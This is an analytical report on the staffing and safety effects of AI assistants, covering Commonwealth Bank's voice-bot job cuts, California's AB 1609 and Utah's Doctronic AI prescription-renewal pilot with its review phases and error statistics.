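Commonwealth Bank's voice bot answers incoming calls and works out what each caller needs. The bank argued that automating simple queries makes it easier and faster for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles and linked 45 of them to the bot.

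Commonwealth Bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. Its staff said calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and accused the bank of not being open about call volumes.

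On 21 August, after a three-week review, the bank reversed the decision. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank also confirmed to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

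The reversal did not cover the other 45 roles or end the union's wider dispute. The Finance Sector Union had another hearing scheduled for 25 August and was asking members for evidence of heavier workloads and of jobs lost to AI or offshoring. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* quotes the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, as saying that the 45 workers it did cover had already endured weeks of stress about paying their bills.

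Even if the bank's figure was right, 2,000 fewer calls a week would probably not have freed 45 people. On a 38-hour week, 45 full-time employees work 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. If a call takes ten minutes and staff spend three-quarters of their paid time on calls, 2,000 calls are work for about 12 people. The bank may have cut the jobs based on a forecast that calls would keep falling, or that the bot would shorten the calls staff still took.

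The bank and the union could also both have been right about the calls. If customers made 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived and 55,000 afterwards, and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, staff would answer 53,000. That is 2,000 fewer than without the bot but 3,000 more than before. A randomised test would have measured the bot's effect, but the bank needed the total number of calls still reaching staff to decide how many people to keep.

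### When the resolution rate misses its forecast

A small error in the forecast resolution rate causes a larger error in the number of staff. Suppose that a company receives 10,000 contacts a day and expects its assistant to resolve 60%, leaving 4,000 for staff. If the assistant resolves only 50%, staff receive 5,000, a quarter more than planned. In general,

extra contacts for staff, as a share of the plan = (forecast rate − actual rate) / (1 − forecast rate)

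If an assistant resolves ten percentage points fewer contacts than forecast, staff must handle 14% more contacts than planned when the forecast was 30%, 50% more when it was 80%, and 100% more when it was 90%. A company that expects its assistant to resolve nearly all contacts therefore needs a more accurate forecast than one that expects it to resolve a third.

A quarter more contacts can lengthen waits by far more than a quarter. Suppose contacts arrive at a steady average rate over a ten-hour day and each takes nine minutes. The planned 4,000 would keep 60 people busy, and the company schedules 66 to allow for busy moments. The standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of about half a minute. If 5,000 contacts arrive instead, 500 come in every hour but the 66 people can finish only 440, so the queue grows by 60 an hour. Less than two hours into the day, a new customer faces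 a 15-minute wait, and by closing time 600 people are waiting, unless some have given up.

The contacts that reach staff are also likely to take longer, because an assistant resolves the easy ones first. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 contacts are easy and take staff 6 minutes each, and the other 4,000 are hard and take 13.5 minutes each. The average is still 9 minutes. In the table, the assistant resolves only easy contacts.

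| Situation | Contacts for staff | Average minutes each | Hours of work a day | People busy at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10,000 | 9 | 1,500 | 150 |
| The plan: 60% resolved, the rest take as long as before | 4,000 | 9 | 600 | 60 |
| 60% resolved, only hard contacts left | 4,000 | 13.5 | 900 | 90 |
| 50% resolved | 5,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50% resolved, plus 2 minutes to read each earlier conversation | 5,000 | 14 | 1,167 | 117 |

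The company planned to need 90 fewer people at any one time, but in the last row it needs only 33 fewer. More than half of the shortfall comes from the longer contacts, which would have occurred even if the assistant had resolved exactly 60%. The assistant still does the work of 33 people, but cutting all 90 would leave the company 57 people short.

Real effects may be smaller than in this invented example. If each T-Tech customer had one session, the company's published results imply that the sessions left to operators took about 11% longer than the old average, compared with 50% in the third row. A handoff can also save time if the assistant has already identified the customer and collected the details.

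How a company reduces its staff affects how easily it can correct a mistake. Engineers can restore the previous version of an assistant within minutes, but a company that has dismissed experienced people must recruit and train new ones. A hiring freeze like Klarna's shrinks a team more slowly than dismissals do and is easier to stop. If 30% of staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, a team of 150 shrinks to 117 in a little over eight months. Managers can watch the queue during that time and resume hiring when waits lengthen. However, the people who leave during a freeze may be those with the most experience of hard cases.

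### When the assistant stops working

An outage sends every contact to staff at once. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026, according to Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). Claude was down for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two. Backspace, a South African telecoms company, sells phone services to businesses, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. It also describes the failures both as services that stopped responding and as "elevated errors and degraded service", which would mean some requests still got through.

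Backspace names no company whose customer service failed that day. A business's assistant usually connects to a model differently from the public chatbot, so a ChatGPT failure does not necessarily stop every assistant built on OpenAI's models. The incident does show that a contract with a second AI provider, a common precaution, may not be enough, because both providers may fail on the same day.

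A three-hour outage of the assistant would leave the company in the example with a long backlog, even if its original plan had been right. All 1,000 contacts an hour would go to the 66 people on duty, who can finish 440, so 1,680 customers would be waiting when the assistant came back. Staff could then clear only 40 of them an hour on top of their normal work, which would take 42 working hours, or more than four days. If the company had instead staffed for the last row of the table, with a tenth to spare, about 440 customers would be waiting after three hours, and staff could clear them in about six hours.

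However, three hours is 0.03% of a year, so it would rarely be worth paying dozens of extra people just to cover outages. The company could take customers' numbers and call them back, put urgent problems such as stolen cards first, and invite the rest to try the assistant again once it recovers. An older menu bot can also keep answering simple questions if it does not depend on the same AI service. The company needs to prepare these measures in advance, because it cannot reopen closed phone lines in an afternoon.

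### What customers say they want

Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, including people buying for businesses. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that 50% found service easier when companies used generative AI, while 87% called the option of reaching a human essential. When Gartner asked people unwilling to use AI for service what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human. Keeping human staff may therefore increase use of the assistant as well as help customers when it fails.

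A company cannot work out how many people to employ from the 87% figure, because customers can want an option they seldom use. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in the same survey, 49% of respondents said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their most recent contact with a company if it had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant. Gartner blames bad past experiences for the gap, but part of it must exist because some companies did not offer a chatbot.

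Only 27% of customers told Gartner they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If people act as they say, failures steadily push customers back to staff. If 20% of conversations go badly and 73% of those customers never return to the assistant, it loses 14.6% of its remaining users in each round of contacts, and 45% are left after five rounds. With a failure rate of 5%, 83% are left. Gartner advises starting with types of issue that the chatbot has a proven record of resolving, and widening its scope only once it is reliable. The calculation supports this, although customers who have no quick alternative will probably return more often than they told Gartner.

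The survey also found that customers were about three times more likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, than the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools can lower a company's resolution rate without adding to its staff's work. If outside tools answer 2,000 of the 6,000 easy questions in the example, 8,000 contacts still reach the company, and the assistant resolves 4,000 of them. Its resolution rate falls from 60% to 50%, but staff still receive 4,000 contacts. The number of contacts that reach staff and the time they take are better guides to staffing than the resolution rate, which also depends on what the company counts, as Airbnb's two figures for the same quarter showed.

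### California's right to reach a person

A California law, AB 1609, will give large companies a legal reason to keep staff available to customers in the state from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026. The Communications Workers of America's District 9, a union, sponsored the bill, and a California Assembly analysis describes the problem as "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies.

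The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue in the United States, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). It protects people whose account address is in California. A covered business may not present a chatbot as a human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable customer could be misled. Customers must be able to ask for a person during regular business hours on every platform where the business provides customer service.

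After such a request, the business must make a good faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give the customer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later hold to 15 minutes and the customer's total waiting time to an hour.

The exceptions are broad:

- The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web contact forms or voicemail messages.
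- A business that offers no telephone service on 1 January 2027 does not have to start one if customers can promptly reach a person in another way.
- Services with a free option are outside the law's definition of services.
- Hospitals and consumer reporting agencies are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules.
- Emergencies, unforeseen circumstances, and information technology or telecommunications outages excuse a failure to comply.

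Lawmakers relaxed the bill as it progressed. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an early version that allowed five minutes to reach a person and ten minutes of total hold time. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that later versions raised the limit to 15 minutes and then added appointments. In a June letter published by CalChamber (2026), a business coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce had asked lawmakers to count callbacks and appointments and to excuse outages. The final law does both.

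The appointment option helps with sudden peaks, because it moves work from a busy hour to a quieter one, but it does not help a company that is always short of staff. In the example, 66 people finish 4,400 contacts a day while 5,000 arrive. Without appointments, about 4,100 of the day's customers would wait longer than 15 minutes. If the company instead booked next-day calls for the 600 customers it could not serve, its backlog would grow by 600 calls a day. After eight days it would reach 4,800, more than the staff could make in a full day.

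The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not specify whether every late connection counts separately. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, so a customer who waits an hour cannot sue under this law. A business also meets the good faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply with the law. A prosecutor would probably find it easier to act against a company that planned for too few people than against one whose forecast was reasonable but wrong.

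CalChamber's letter also asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would meet the requirement, or only one qualified to solve the problem. The final definition covers any employee, contractor or representative who provides direct customer service or support, and it does not require that person to have the authority to fix the customer's problem. A company could meet the time limit with someone who has no more power to issue a refund than the chatbot. The limits on later holds discourage this only if the customer then has to wait for someone else.

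PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs to human staff into their AI service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Companies therefore no longer pay both Zendesk and their own staff for the same conversation. But the pricing also gives Zendesk a reason to keep customers away from humans, since it earns nothing from the conversations they finish. A company using such a product should check how many customers ask for a person and how many of them reach one.

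## Utah: prescription renewals released under a state agreement

California's law limits how long customers wait for a person but lets each company decide when its assistant is ready. In Utah, the state helped make that decision for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Its maker, the health technology company Doctronic, needed the state's help because only licensed professionals may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust the rules for one AI product for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

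The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite its title. Its safeguards come from a proposal that Doctronic wrote.

### Why start with renewals?

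People who take the same medicine for years need a new authorisation whenever their refills run out. A doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, so the system only has to decide whether the patient should continue. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Delays in renewal also do harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed.

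The same memorandum acknowledges that a patient's past records matter most in long-term illness. Someone whose kidneys are failing may feel no different and answer every question honestly, even though a blood test would show that the dose is now too high.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. According to the memorandum, the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That last exclusion is incomplete, because the memorandum also recommends laboratory tests for patients taking any of four listed drugs: three blood thinners and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone.

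### From selfie to pharmacy

Patients confirm that they are in Utah and supply a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Under the agreement, they also photograph the pill bottle or its label. The software then searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription.

Next, a chatbot confirms the drug and dose and asks what the medicine is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines, recent changes in health and laboratory tests that are due. If nothing raises a concern, the system approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply.

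A request goes to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. The doctor works for Doctronic's own telehealth service, and the video visit was free at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026). When an Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system rejected the request and offered a video visit. But if the software cannot match the patient to the bottle, the agreement provides only an email address for technical support, which is a poor fallback for someone about to run out of heart medicine.

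The proposal also includes free identity checks for patients. But Medical Economics reported a $4 charge per renewal, which Doctronic said covered identity checks and retrieving records. The office can change the terms in writing, so it may have allowed the charge.

### 250 patients or 250 per drug class?

| Phase | Who is covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
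| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fortune (2026), Axios and Medical Economics reported a stricter first phase, in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The drug list has nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Doctronic may have adopted this rule voluntarily, but the agreement requires reviews for only 250 patients in total. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the lower number.

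In Phase 1, Doctronic must measure how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. The agreement does not set a passing score for any of these measures. The approval rate is also a poor measure of safety, since a system that approved every request would score 100%.

The agreement also does not name anyone who must authorise the next phase. Read literally, it lets the 251st patient's renewal go straight to the pharmacy. However, state officials promise in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Phase 2 will begin only after the system has shown consistent safety in Phase 1. The office can enforce this because it may impose further safeguards or end the agreement.

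### What 250 clean cases would prove

If doctors found no serious error among 250 patients, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, Phase 1 would have a 78% chance of finding none, and Phases 1 and 2 together would have a 29% chance. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, that error rate would produce about 20 dangerous mistakes, and the Phase 3 reviews would probably include only one or two of them.

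The evidence is much weaker for any single kind of drug. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, Phase 1 would include about five patients taking them. Five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. The rule reported in the press would have required 250 cases for blood thinners alone, so the difference between the two versions of the rule matters most for the most dangerous drugs.

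A reviewing doctor can also miss what the AI missed, because the doctor judges the renewal from the information the chatbot collected. If the patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, both may approve a blood thinner that could cause serious bleeding.

### Results after five months

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The rates in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* work out as follows for every 100 requests:

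| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved on the available information | 2 |
| Send to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Send to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The state emphasises that at least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. This measure favours the system, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals the first approved. The first doctors' agreement rate, 91%, is a fairer starting point, although many of their objections were evidently matters of judgment. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review.

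The two requests in the third row matter most, because in Phase 3 most such renewals would reach the pharmacy unchecked. At 20,000 requests a year, there would be more than 400 such renewals. Their seriousness matters as much as their number, and the early signs are good. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that there had been no serious safety incidents and that every disagreement between the AI and a doctor was rated "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower.

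Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more requests. This would save some patients an unnecessary consultation, but the additional approvals would come from cases that the AI had treated as doubtful, and the earlier results provide little evidence of how well it handles those alone. The state seems aware of this danger. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

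The pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it, far below what the founders expected, or the state had kept full review in place longer than the agreement requires. Doctronic described Phase 2 to Fierce Healthcare as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

### Who reports harm, and who pays for it

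Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and refusals, the doctors' agreement rates, complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bad reaction will probably go to a hospital, which may not know that an AI renewed the prescription, so Doctronic may never hear of it. The state could look for such cases by comparing the list of renewals with hospital records.

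Under the agreement, the licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals. The division also waives most disciplinary action against a doctor whose name appears on a renewal but who relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. Injured patients can still sue the company and its doctors.

Doctronic's terms of service seemed to undercut that right. In them, the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The company says it carries malpractice insurance for the AI. But the courts have yet to decide whether the maker of such a system bears a doctor's responsibility, as the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting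 with a new role for AI* (2026).

Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. This power is broader than a stop rule, but officials would have to notice a problem, agree that it was serious and act. T-Tech's software, by contrast, switches off a failing topic automatically.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after its launch, and they objected that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

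This reply justified continuing Phase 1, but it did not address the board's main concern, which was what happens when that approval ends. The office's memorandum has the same weakness. The office considered requiring access to a patient's full health record for renewal, but decided that Doctronic should only encourage patients to share the record or book a free consultation. One reason was that doctors review every renewal in Phase 1. A better reason was that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

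The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic had offered a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Those were urgent-care visits, so the study did not test whether the AI could tell when a long-term medicine had become unsafe. A supporter of AI prescribing at the Cicero Institute, a think tank, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears, but such fears would not make Bressman's point about the evidence wrong.

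Outside security testers found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The state replied that its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed limits block controlled substances. It remains unclear how well the system resists someone seeking one of the listed drugs under false pretences, although the identity and prescription checks make that harder.

The criticism changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions and doctor's visits for blood thinners. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, lists one drug removed, clearer procedures for others, revised liability terms and outside checks of Doctronic's data. The state and the board have also formed a joint working group.

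### New pilots in October

The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026. It allows one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the office granted it. By then, Utah already had a similar agreement with another company, Legion, for psychiatric drugs, again with a doctor checking the first 250 requests. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added three pilots in early October, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review.

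Nolla Health's acne system writes first prescriptions and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is usually less dangerous than heart disease, but the AI has no earlier decision by a doctor to rely on. Doctronic's results therefore offer little support for letting AI write first prescriptions, and the new pilot needs its own evidence.

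### When a regulator holds the gate

Airbnb set its own release gates and could have lowered them without telling anyone. Doctronic needs the state's written approval to change its safety plan, and outsiders can read the plan and object to it, as the medical board did. A regulator can also require things a company has little reason to offer, such as better terms for injured patients.

But how strict a regulator's gate is depends on its wording. Utah accepted a company's proposal whose gates had no numbers, unlike Airbnb's. The office also depends largely on Doctronic for its data, and its job under the law is to foster innovation as well as protect the public. The licensing division, which is not tasked with fostering innovation, had to agree to the pilot, but the doctors on its advisory board had no say before the launch.

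The state could still set a number of patients whose renewals doctors must review. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, doctors would need to review about 3,000 patients' renewals without finding a serious error. At two minutes per patient, this would take about 100 hours. Finding the patients would be harder, because if the first 250 took seven months to arrive, 3,000 would take seven years at the same rate. A shadow test in a large clinic would be much faster, because the AI could assess renewals that doctors were already handling. The full health record would also be available to check its decisions.
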